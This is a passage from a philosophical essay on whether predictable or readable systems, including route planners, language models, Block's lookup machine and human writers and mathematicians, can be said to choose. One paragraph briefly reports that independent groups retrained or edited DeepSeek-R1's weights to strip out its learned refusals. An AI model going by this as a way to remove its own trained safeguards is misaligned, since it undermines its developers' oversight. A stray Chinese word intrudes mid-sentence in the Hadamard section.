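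Passing the test is evidence about what a system will believe, which is much less than evidence that it chooses. Lloyd mostly keeps to this, but he also writes that the operating system seems to meet all the criteria for free will, and nothing in his proofs supports that. Even the claim about belief looks doubtful for actual phones, which fit the four answers fairly well and have no opinions about free will. (Lloyd's reply would probably be that programmers could build an operating system that answers questions about itself.)

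Cheating is also easy. Lloyd points out that someone could wire a very simple device to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. He isn't worried, because he designed the test for systems that want to examine their own sense of freedom, and a system that cheats would deceive only itself. But an observer therefore can't use the test to find out whether the device chooses.

### Aaronson's prediction game

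No one can reliably guess a random-number generator's next number, but anyone can work out the odds. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013) builds on this difference in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He distinguishes "free will", parts of which he thinks may lie outside science, from "freedom", a kind of physical unpredictability that scientists could investigate.

He proposes a game to replace the question of whether someone is free. A predictor examines a subject with any technology that physics allows, as long as it leaves the subject intact, and then gives probabilities for what the subject will do. It can keep its predictions secret until afterwards, so the subject can't spoil them by doing the opposite. The game also gets around Lloyd's theorem to some extent, since the predictor only has to deal with the subject in front of it.

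The predictor succeeds if the subject's behaviour looks like a random sample from the probabilities the predictor gave, even if some individual predictions are wrong. It can succeed with a generator that picks numbers from one to six by giving each number a probability of one in six. Aaronson therefore counts a computer with a random-number generator as mechanistic, along with the thermostat.

A subject could beat the predictor only if its choices had what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody could attach probabilities to them. Nobody knows when a radioactive nucleus will decay, but physicists know how likely it is to decay within the next hour, so the uncertainty about its decay isn't Knightian. A robot that acted on random numbers from such a nucleus would be no freer than the nucleus. Aaronson uses the distinction between Knightian uncertainty and randomness to answer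 the old argument that every event is either determined or random and so can't be free. An undetermined event might have no probability, and then it would not be random in the statistician's sense.

It is unclear whether any such events exist. Aaronson looks for them in the starting conditions of the universe, because physical laws give probabilities only once those conditions are given. He suggests that some quantum states might have survived undisturbed since the beginning, and that a brain might amplify them into behaviour. A predictor couldn't copy these states in advance, since quantum mechanics doesn't allow perfect copies of unknown quantum states. He says he remains sceptical of this picture.

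He also considers several objections. Advertisers can predict a fair amount of what people do, but winning the game takes far more than that. The weather is a harder case, because it might amplify tiny events as a brain does, yet nobody thinks that a storm chooses where to go. A third objection involves a computer that runs an intelligent program and gets its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If gerbils are unpredictable in Aaronson's sense, the computer is free, but would no longer be if an ordinary random-number generator replaced the gerbil. Aaronson replies that the intelligent and unpredictable parts of this machine are easy to separate, which may not be true of a brain.

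That reply implies that unpredictability isn't enough by itself, because the gerbil's contribution has to be mixed up with the intelligence before it counts. Aaronson would accept this, since he regards Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient. Unpredictability doesn't seem necessary for choice in the more modest sense, because the route planner makes choices that anyone with a copy of the program and its data can predict.

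### Agency as a gap between a system and its observer

A more recent proposal, *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025), includes something like unpredictability in its definition of agency. It describes two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs, and the system uses this difference to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of the system.

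Their examples include the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken the association. An observer still using the old rule to predict their behaviour would have started making mistakes, because the bacteria had reorganised themselves.

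Horibe and Suzuki warn that the external gap is more than a failure of prediction. Even if an observer's model fitted a system perfectly, Horibe and Suzuki would still ask how the fit came about. They deny agency to a rolling stone, to the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, and to language models, because training shapes language models to meet an objective that somebody else specified. On their account, a bacterium has minimal agency and humans have the most.

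In this framework, these verdicts depend on whether a system generates its own constraints or gets them from a designer, not on how hard it is to predict. Language models can surprise their makers, while a bacterium swimming towards sugar is not very surprising. When conditions change, the gap is supposed to reveal where a system's constraints come from, but an observer whose model stops working can't immediately tell whether the system has reorganised itself or the model was poor to begin with. Horibe and Suzuki admit that their measures are still evaluations from outside the system.

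### People with firm reasons

People who know what they want are often easy to predict. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he orders a non-alcoholic one whenever he goes to a restaurant, and friends who know this can predict his order. He argues that the choice is still his. His friends succeed because they understand his reasons, and this doesn't show that he lacks the capacity to order something else. (On his view, an agent can have several options even when physics allows only one outcome.)

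List says that unpredictability is neither required for free will nor even helpful. His condition of causal control suggests why it wouldn't help. If a person's intention controls what she does, anyone who knows the intention can usually predict the action. Someone whose actions varied regardless of her intentions would be harder to predict and would have less control.

Aaronson, by contrast, finds it hard to see why anyone would still credit a system with free will if an outsider could predict it completely, in practice and not just in principle, since we would then understand how it works. This has some intuitive force, especially if one imagines a machine that prints tomorrow's decisions today. But understanding how a system weighs its options doesn't show that it isn't weighing them. A complete account of List's behaviour would have to include his dislike of alcohol, or whatever in his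 brain amounts to it.

Being predictable isn't evidence of choice either, since thermostats are predictable. What a predictor needs to know is more informative. List's friends rely on his preferences, and they would change their prediction if he acquired a taste for wine. Someone predicting a simple thermostat needs only the temperature and the setting.

### Where the impression of freedom comes from

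Unpredictability helps explain why choices feel free to the people who make them. Lloyd cites surveys from several cultures in which most people said both that the world is mechanistic, or even deterministic, and that they have free will. He thinks it is rational to hold both views, because even someone whose decisions were settled long ago would have to deliberate to find out what they were.

This can't be the full explanation. Someone adding up a long column of figures doesn't know the total until she has finished, but she doesn't feel free to decide what it will be. Feeling free seems to require that she also regard the result as up to her. Schwarz's idea that people represent their own actions as having effects but no causes might supply the missing part of the explanation.

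Unpredictability has a similar effect on observers. When people can't predict a machine's behavior from its mechanism, they tend to talk about what it wants. Lloyd jokes that computers become "unpredictable – even imperious" as they grow more powerful. Gamblers plead with dice for much the same reason. But this impression depends on how much the observer knows, which has no bearing on whether the system chooses. A friend who has read all of a poet's work might predict the word "rabbit" when a stranger would not, but the poet would have weighed the same words in either case.

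List distinguishes free will from the experience of it, and argues that a system could have either without the other. Choice and the experience of choosing can also occur separately. A route planner compares routes without feeling free, and Lloyd would still have chosen his chile rellenos if he had known in advance, as his wife did, that he would order them.

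## Selection that can be read: how software agents pick what happens next

The route planner's whole selection fits on half a page. Suppose a traveller asks for the quickest way to the airport, and the program has three routes to compare. For each route it stores the driving time on a clear road, the driving time in a traffic jam, and the probability of a jam. It calculates the last column from the other three. (The figures are invented.)

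| Route | Minutes if clear | Minutes if jammed | Chance of a jam | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 25 | 75 | 0.2 | 35 |
| Ring road | 36 | 46 | 0.1 | 37 |
| Town centre | 38 | 58 | 0.5 | 48 |

An option's expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here the values are times, so the motorway's expected time is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 35 minutes. The program compares the three options' expected times and returns the motorway, which has the shortest.

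An observer can read this selection in full and work out what would have changed the result. If p is the chance of a jam on the motorway, the expected motorway time is 25 + 50p minutes, so the planner would switch to the ring road if p rose above 0.24.

The observer can also see when the criterion is wrong for the job. A traveller whose gate closes in 50 minutes should probably take the ring road, which always gets there in time, because the motorway is too slow one time in five. The planner still returns the motorway, because a programmer wrote a line of code that minimises expected time. A programmer could change the criterion by rewriting that line.

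Real maps contain too many routes to list. A driver who passes ten junctions with three ways out of each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. A planner can instead build routes piece by piece, always extending the one with the smallest total so far and dropping any that reaches a junction later than another route. It never scores most of the alternatives in full, but a programmer can make it print every route it dropped, with the total at that point.

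Part of the selection may still be hidden, even with the table. If the 0.2 came from a program that learned from years of traffic records, a reader can trace the selection back to that number but not to how the program arrived at it.

### The loop around a language model

In practice, an AI agent is a language model with access to tools, according to Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. A tool might be a search engine or a booking site. An ordinary program runs the loop that connects them:

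1. The program puts the user's request and a description of the tools into one text and passes it to the model.
2. The model continues the text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
3. If the continuation contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the tool's result to the text and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

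Suppose a user wants the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The model produces a search request, and the program runs it and returns three trains, at £31, £44 and £58. On the next pass, the model produces a request to book the £31 train, and the program books it. The program does not compare fares, and would have booked the £58 train if the model had requested it.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model only predicts the next token. His example is GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The loop clearly adds a lot of ability, but the selection of what to look up still happens inside the model. (Many agents also write out reasoning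 between calls, though whether it gives their real reasons is a separate question.)

Most current software agents don't make one important selection, whether to act at all, because a request or a schedule starts them. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that has to make this choice. It receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The signals don't determine which to raise first, or whether to interrupt. Dias Ferreira argues that agency depends on how a system's parts are organised, so having a model, a memory, tools and a planner isn't enough to make a system an agent. His paper is purely theoretical, but the train example gives his argument some support, since nobody could work out from a list of the agent's parts what compares the fares.

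### One draw

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score. The surrounding program turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of a word = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all words)

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user can change. Suppose that a model has reached a point in a poem where only three words are possible, with these invented scores:

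| Word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| habit | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| carrot | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

At a temperature of 1, raising e to each score gives roughly 5, 3 and 2. These add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A lower temperature raises the probability of the highest-scoring word, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal.

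The program then lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "Rabbit" covers 0 to 0.5, "habit" covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "carrot" covers 0.8 to 1. A random-number generator produces 0.62, which falls in the range for "habit", so the next word is "habit".

The draw determines which word appears but adds no reason for choosing it, because the scores already reflect anything in the system that favours one word over another. The generator produced 0.62 without any information about the poem. If the program had listed "habit" before "rabbit", "rabbit" would have covered 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.62 would have selected it, though the order of the list has nothing to do with poetry.

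If the scores come from an evaluation, the model has done about as much choosing as a diner who picks a shortlist of two dishes and then tosses a coin. Someone might object that the system can't have chosen "habit", because the scores favoured "rabbit". But the scores also gave "habit" a better chance than "carrot", and gave thousands of other words almost no chance.

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the word with the highest score instead. The system still selects one word out of three, "rabbit", but without a draw. In practice, tiny rounding differences between runs can change the word when two scores are nearly equal.

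A programmer can point to the few lines of code that pick the next word. Those lines alone are a poor candidate for the chooser because, like the route planner's routine for comparing two totals, they would work equally well on numbers from any other source. If the system chooses at all, the choosing must include the computation that produced the scores.

### What the weights leave out

That computation runs on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and repeat every step. They can then read the alternatives, which are listed in the vocabulary, and the result, but the criterion for selecting among the alternatives remains hard to read.

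In a typical model, the score for "rabbit" is the sum of thousands of products, each a number from the model's internal state times a number stored for that word. A reader could check that the products add up to 1.61 and still not know whether the score was high because "rabbit" rhymes, because rabbits eat carrots, or because the line appeared in the training data. In the route planner, a programmer labelled the 0.2 "chance of a jam", and the rest of the program uses it as one. The model's numbers have no such labels because no one wrote them.

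A single weight also takes part in many unrelated computations. A model stores many things across the same set of numbers, which researchers call "superposition", and *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that large models can store even individual training examples this way. A search for a single weight that makes "rabbit" rhyme with "grab it" would therefore probably not find one.

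The code around a model is much easier to read and change than what the model has learned. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. In the company's own app, filters on its servers interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training also taught the model to avoid these topics. The company could switch off a filter and know what would happen. To remove the learned refusals, independent groups had to retrain the model on uncensored answers or edit the weights, then test what else had changed. A user of the app would have trouble telling whether a filter or the model had blocked an answer, and Lin notes that when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't establish which behavior comes from the filters and which from the model.

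Some systems use a readable rule to select among proposals from an opaque process. FunSearch, another of Lin's examples, uses a language model to propose mathematical constructions and a separate program to score them. Anyone can read the scoring program to see why a construction won, but not why the model proposed it. The film director Bennett Miller did roughly the reverse when he generated more than 100,000 images with an AI system and picked about 20 for an exhibition, using a criterion in his head.

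Weights are hard to read, so verdicts about models are less secure than verdicts about planners. What Miehling and colleagues call functional agency requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They say that a self-driving car models how steering affects its position, while a language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. An engineer who wrote the steering model can check the claim about the car in the code, but the claim about the language model is a hypothesis about what training produced. The experiment in which swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento suggests that there is at least some structure between prompt and response.

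### Block's machine of stored answers

A system can behave like a thinker even when its workings are completely readable. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test. To build it, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

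When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge answers, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and picks again. The machine would have something sensible to say whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, Ryle was wrong to say that intelligent performances simply are the workings of a mind.

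Block's example is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, but it also applies to choice. The machine has alternatives of a sort, since many stored conversations may match, but it doesn't rank them. It only compares strings of letters and doesn't represent what a reply would lead to, such as the judge laughing or taking offence. So it selects its replies without choosing them. The route planner comes closer to choosing, even though it can't hold a conversation.

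Block says the machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it processes information, perhaps related to general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't be more precise.

One reply is that the programmers did the choosing. Block largely agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, he says, the programmers may remark that their colleague Jones thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible remarks that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas Jones finished his work before the conversation began.

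Block denies that this reply makes every program's choices the programmer's. A machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would show its own intelligence, he argues, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a lot to produce it. The route planner is a modest example. Its programmer supplied the criterion, but the program was the first to compare those three routes in that morning's traffic.

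The stored-answer machine is unintelligent because it only looks up its replies, not because programmers thought of them. The programmers' work explains why the replies are good. Block points out in a footnote that if the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would be no more intelligent, even though nobody would have thought of its replies.

Another reply is that the machine is physically impossible. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his counterexample only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

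That seems right about the concept, but the size of the table matters to anyone testing a real machine. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a similar table covering any conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. The table is finite, so no theorem about what computers can compute rules it out, but it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. On Block's figures, every extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations by 10¹⁵. A machine of ordinary size that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic the judge chooses must therefore use a method that needs less storage than a table of whole conversations.

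Dennett suggested to Block defining intelligence as responding sensibly without exponential growth in the resources needed. Block replied that this definition supports his view, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that meeting this definition was enough for intelligence. A computer could simulate a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body, and solving the same equations for another hour needn't require exponentially more resources. Block is inclined to say that this computer doesn't think either, though he concedes that his argument is incomplete. This case is harder than that of the stored answers. If the person were a poet comparing "rabbit" with "habit", something in the calculation would correspond to the comparison, but nobody could find it by reading the laws of physics.

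Language models are not Block's machine, because a trillion weights are nowhere near enough to store its lookup table. Lin writes that most of what models produce recombines patterns from many sources. But models do store some passages word for word, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that GPT-4 produced some of its answers by reproducing its training data, exactly or approximately. A model's size can't rule out that it memorized a particular couplet, since one line takes up almost no room.

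### Whether understanding a mechanism removes its agency

Alan Turing observed in 1948 that people are less inclined to see intelligence in a machine once they can explain and predict its behaviour, so one person may find it intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. To many people, a system likewise seems to have less agency as its mechanism becomes clearer.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, seems to support this. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords and giving a stock response to the highest-ranked one. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it responded to "father", which ranked above "everybody". Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Someone who had read the rules probably wouldn't do the same. Even people who haven't read them lose the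 impression of agency fairly soon. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that this happens with ELIZA but that the impression survives with current language models.

Reading ELIZA's rules showed that it had never had agency, since its ranking of keywords doesn't represent what a reply would bring about. Reading a program can also strengthen the case for agency. Someone who assumed that a route planner looks up a stored route for each destination would learn from the code that it compares possible routes, and would have more reason to say that it chooses.

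If understanding a system removed its agency, the planner would count as choosing from the traveller's point of view but not from the programmer's, on the same trip. List's allowance for systems too complex to explain in any other way comes close to implying this, since engineers may later find another explanation. It is simpler to say that the engineers would then have a new way to describe the system, which would not change whether it compares alternatives.

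Psychologists have studied the intuition in how people judge one another, mostly by asking about blame. *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain* describes research in which judges gave a psychopath a shorter sentence after expert testimony on the neurobiology of his condition. It adds that such effects are far from absolute, and that people who excuse wrongdoing in a deterministic world when asked in the abstract may still condemn a concrete case. *Self-serving beliefs about science* proposes that people accept scientific explanations more readily for their own bad deeds than for other people's. If so, they are probably not just following the evidence about mechanisms.

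The kind of explanation also affects how people judge an act. *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* reports that people excuse an act more readily when its causes are described as neurobiological than when they are described as conscious thoughts, and that most people still hold someone responsible when that person's thoughts made the act inevitable. The paper suggests that describing neurons makes it seem as if conscious thought played no part. If so, people are reacting to what the explanation leaves out. These studies measure blame, not agency, but they count against the idea that any explanation of an act makes the actor seem less like an agent.

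People's sense of their own agency may be harder to dislodge. *Postdiction* argues that the feeling of free choice would survive a full explanation, just as red still looks red to someone who knows how the eye works. The paper concedes that there are no data on this.

A complete explanation of how the poet arrived at "rabbit" might include a moment when she considered "habit" and found it dull, which would explain her choice. Or it might show that she had read the line as a child and it simply came back to her, in which case she was more like Block's machine than she thought.

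## Selection that cannot be read: how writers, composers and mathematicians pick

Mathematicians, composers and novelists, like poets, often cannot say where an idea came from. Some have tried to work out what their minds were doing before they had it.

### Poincaré's omnibus

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré describes how he made one of his main discoveries. For fifteen days he tried to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had proved that such functions do exist. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, continued the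 conversation he was having, and checked the result when he got home.

Poincaré thought that to invent is to choose. Anybody can combine mathematical ideas, but nearly all the combinations are useless, so the skill is in finding the few good ones. Yet this didn't feel to him like choosing, because most of the useless combinations never entered his mind, whereas a shopper looks through samples one after another. He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have already passed an earlier exam.

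Poincaré considered two explanations of how combinations are selected before they become conscious. The first was that the unconscious mind has good judgement and forms only promising combinations, which would arguably make it a better mathematician than the conscious mind. He said he would hate to accept this. He preferred to think that the unconscious forms huge numbers of combinations blindly, and that only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious.

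His evidence was that some of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, and that these would almost always have been elegant if they had been true. We would expect this if ideas reach consciousness because they are elegant. But an unconscious mind with good judgement might also judge by elegance, so the evidence doesn't favour his explanation over the one he disliked.

Poincaré also noticed that no mind could try every combination, and that a random sample would probably miss the good ones. He suggested that conscious work limits which ideas get combined. He pictured ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. Days of conscious work unhook some of them, and these keep colliding after the mathematician has turned to something else.

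If Poincaré was right, his idea on the omnibus was close to a choice in the modest sense. His brain represented the alternatives, and the result depended on how they affected his sense of beauty. He insisted that no machine could do this work, because the rules that guide it are too delicate to state. That doesn't follow, because a language model is a machine and nobody can state its criterion for its next word either.

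### Hadamard's survey

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1945) argued in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* that the unconscious selects ideas as well as combining them. He quoted the poet Paul Valéry: "It takes two to invent anything." One makes up combinations and the other chooses among them, and Valéry thought that genius lay mostly in the choosing. A sense of beauty can favour some ideas over others without being a second mathematician, so this account need not start Ryle's regress, as it would if Valéry's "two" were taken literally.

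The biologist Charles Nicolle called discovery an accident. Hadamard replied that chance can't explain why Nicolle discovered the cause of typhus and none of his nurses did. Other people thought a break helps only because it rests the mind or lets it forget a false lead. Hadamard accepted this for someone who solves a problem by starting again after several months. He rejected it for the idea Poincaré had while boarding an omnibus, because Poincaré was chatting at the time and the idea took less than a second. Hadamard's objection seems reasonable, although it relies on Poincaré's memory of an event more than 25 years earlier.

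Hadamard also asked mathematicians in America what mental images they used, but not how they selected ideas. Nearly all of them, like Hadamard himself, worked with vague images and avoided words and algebraic symbols. When Hadamard went through the proof that some prime number is greater than 11, he saw the primes up to 11 as "a confused mass" and their product as a point some way off. The images helped him hold the argument together but contained none of its steps. A mathematician could therefore watch his own thoughts closely and still not see why one idea led to the next.

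Hadamard criticised a mathematical journal's earlier survey because most respondents were obscure and nobody had asked them about their failures. The第二 omission matters more, because people remember the sudden idea that solved a problem and probably forget many that led nowhere. A later survey that used some of Hadamard's questions included five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Simon Fraser University's *Eureka mathematicians find solutions in unexpected places* (2004) reports that the mathematicians readily accepted that chance plays a huge part in their work. What feels like chance to them may be a process they can't observe.

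For music, Hadamard relied on a letter in which Mozart supposedly wrote that melodies crowded into his mind and that he had no idea where they came from. Most scholars now think the letter is a forgery. Beethoven's sketchbooks are better evidence, because they contain many versions of the same themes, and he discarded most of those versions. A reader can compare many of the alternatives with the finished work, but has to guess what criterion he used to choose.

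### Characters who refuse

Some novelists report that their characters do the choosing. Enid Blyton wrote that she sometimes laughed at a character's joke as she typed it, thought she couldn't have come up with it in a hundred years, and then wondered who had. Sara Paretsky said that her detective, V. I. Warshawski, refused to go to prison in one novel until Paretsky promised her true love.

Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi (2003), in *The Illusion of Independent Agency*, investigated how common this is. They recruited 50 people who had written fiction for at least five years, 17 of whom had published some of it. The recruitment notices didn't mention the illusion. Each writer talked about a favourite character, and the interviewers gradually asked more direct questions, such as whether the character had ever seemed to be writing the story while the writer just listened. Two of the researchers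 then rated the transcripts:

| Experience of the illusion | Writers |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Minimal | 22 |
| Moderate | 19 |
| Extensive | 5 |

Of the 50 writers, 46 (92%) had some experience of the illusion, but for nearly half of them it was minimal. Direct questions may also have encouraged people to agree. An earlier pilot study avoided this problem by using replies on a writers' website to a question about bringing characters to life. About a quarter of the methods in these replies involved watching the characters or talking to them, although nobody had asked about either.

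Taylor and her colleagues suggest that the illusion comes with practice. An experienced driver changes gear without noticing, and writers who imagine a character every day might similarly stop noticing that they are doing the imagining. If so, more experienced writers should have the illusion more strongly. Published writers scored higher than unpublished ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

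A larger survey gives some support to this explanation. Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues surveyed 181 writers at the Edinburgh International Book Festival for *‘I’ve learned I need to treat my characters like people’* (2020), and 63% said they heard their characters' voices. About 13% described at least one character as fully independent. Another 27% said characters became independent only once the story reached a certain point, as we would expect if the independence comes from practice, and 22% said it happened occasionally. Only 12% of the invited guests took part, and the invitation mentioned characters' voices, so writers who heard them may have been more likely to answer.

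OnFiction's *Research Bulletin Minds of Their Own* (2008) reports that 30 of the 33 distinguished writers *The Paris Review* asked said they made discoveries while writing. Some of the discoveries were about characters behaving unexpectedly. Mathematicians seem to have a similar experience. *Expert mathematicians experience multi-modal hallucinations that develop across time* reports that nearly all the mathematicians in a survey had something like sensory experiences of mathematical objects, which tended to develop as they gained experience. But not all writers have the illusion that their characters act independently. Literary Hub's *How Do Some Authors “Lose Control” of Their Characters?* describes a panel at which one writer said her characters disobeyed her and another said he was in complete control of his.

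The experience may be less strange than it sounds. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes a writer who compared it to seeing a dress in a shop window and hearing her mother say it won't wash well. Most people can predict, without working it out, what someone they know would say. A novelist who knows a character well could do the same, and the prediction might conflict with the plot. When Warshawski "refused" to go to prison, Paretsky had perhaps judged that the scene didn't suit the character.

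A writer may make a choice that feels to her as if somebody else made it. The novelist John Fowles admitted that an idea he credited to his character Charles might have crossed his own mind. He still insisted that it seemed to come from Charles, and called himself the most reliable witness. He was a good witness to how the idea felt, but we can learn little from that about what produced it.

### Blind variation and selective retention

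The psychologist Donald Campbell turned accounts like Poincaré's into a general theory in 1960. He argued that people gain new knowledge by a process with three steps:

1. The person produces variations without knowing which of them will work.
2. A consistent criterion picks out some of the variations.
3. The person keeps these and can use them as material for the next round.

A process can be blind without being random. A radar that sweeps the whole sky in a fixed order is blind, because where it points doesn't depend on where the aircraft is.

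Natural selection follows the same three steps. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the animal, the environment eliminates some variants, and the survivors pass on their genes. Nobody chooses anything, so these steps alone don't make a selection a choice. Thinking differs because a person can test an idea against what she knows before acting on it. A mathematician can reject a proof without publishing it, whereas natural selection eliminates a mutation only through the deaths of animals that carry it.

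Critics mostly dispute the word "blind". The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that people who know a field look in promising directions from the start. Poincaré's image of ideas as hooked atoms seems to support him, because in that image conscious work determines which ideas are free to collide.

Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to develop Campbell's theory, replied that blindness is a matter of degree. He described each possible idea with three numbers from 0 to 1. The probability that the person will think of it at first is p, its usefulness is u, and v is how well the person already knows its usefulness. He then defined:

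sightedness of an idea = p × u × v

creativity of an idea = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose that the poet needs a rhyme for "grab it". With invented figures, three possible endings might score as follows:

| Ending | p | u | v | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| inhabit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| carrot | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

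"Rabbit" works, but the poet was likely to think of it and already knew it would work, so it isn't very creative. "Inhabit" works just as well and surprises her. "Carrot" doesn't rhyme, so it scores zero on both measures.

The formulas make the theory clearer but harder to test. By definition, a highly creative idea has a low p and a low v, so it can't be highly sighted, whatever mental process produced it.

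Picasso's *Guernica* has served as a test case because he dated his sketches for it. Simonton found that the sketches didn't get steadily closer to the finished painting, as they should have if Picasso had known what he was aiming for. Robert Weisberg, a critic of the theory, pointed out that the basic composition was already there on the first day. They could both be right, since an artist can know roughly what he wants and still have to try out the details.

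Choice depends less than creativity does on how blind the variation is. If the poet's brain had produced rhymes at random and she had picked "rabbit" because it made the line funny, she would still have chosen it.

### Scans of people improvising

Brain scans let researchers study creative work without relying on what people say about it. Charles Limb and Allen Braun (2008) scanned six professional jazz pianists while they played a memorised tune and while they improvised. During improvisation, activity fell in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and self-monitoring, and rose in an area nearer the middle of the brain. Limb and Braun suggested that improvisers partly suspend deliberate control.

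But Sara Bengtsson and her colleagues (2007) had scanned eleven classical pianists and found more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they improvised. The musicians differed in training and task, and with so few of them it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

Melissa Ellamil and colleagues (2012) tried to separate having ideas from judging them. Fifteen art and design students in a brain scanner alternated between drawing book covers and evaluating what they had drawn. Brain areas involved in memory were more active while they drew, and areas involved in deliberate control were more active while they evaluated. Siyuan Liu and colleagues (2015) found that poets' control areas became less active while they composed and more active again when they revised. The drop was larger in experts than in novices.

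These results fit the idea that people often produce material first and judge it afterwards. But the experimenters told their subjects when to create and when to evaluate, so the separation was partly built into the tasks. The scanners also measured changes in blood flow over several seconds, and a poet can think of a rhyme much faster than that. Low activity in a control area doesn't show that the brain wasn't evaluating anything, since other areas might have been doing so, as Poincaré's theory would require. Scans of this kind also couldn't show whether a poet's brain had represented "habit" before she wrote "rabbit".

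### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, argues that art results from making many choices. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story requires about ten thousand choices, which the writer makes "consciously or unconsciously". Someone who gives a language model a hundred-word prompt makes only about a hundred choices. The program has to fill in the rest, and Chiang thinks it does so by averaging the choices of other writers or by imitating one of them.

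He also argues that the program makes no artistic choices of its own. Language requires an intention to communicate, and he thinks a program that feels and desires nothing can't have one. When ChatGPT produces the words "I am happy to see you", it isn't happy to see anybody. He compares this to the large spots on a butterfly's wings, which can fool birds into seeing a predator's eyes.

Chiang accepts that writers make some choices "unconsciously", so he can't object to a model's selections on the grounds that they are hidden. He also can't object that they are mechanical, because he says in an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that free will is compatible with determinism and even requires it. His case against the model therefore has to rest on averaging or on the lack of desire.

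The averaging argument is the weaker of the two. Averaging may well explain why so much machine-written prose is bland, but a model also has to find a word that fits the line it is writing. Averaging poorly describes what Claude did when researchers suppressed "rabbit" and it switched to "habit".

The model's lack of desire is a more serious objection to calling it an artist, but it is less clear that this lack counts against saying it chooses. The route planner compares routes without wanting to go anywhere, and Chiang gives no reason why comparing rhymes should be different. He might reply that the planner has a clear criterion, whereas a writer has to care about something to prefer one good sentence to another.

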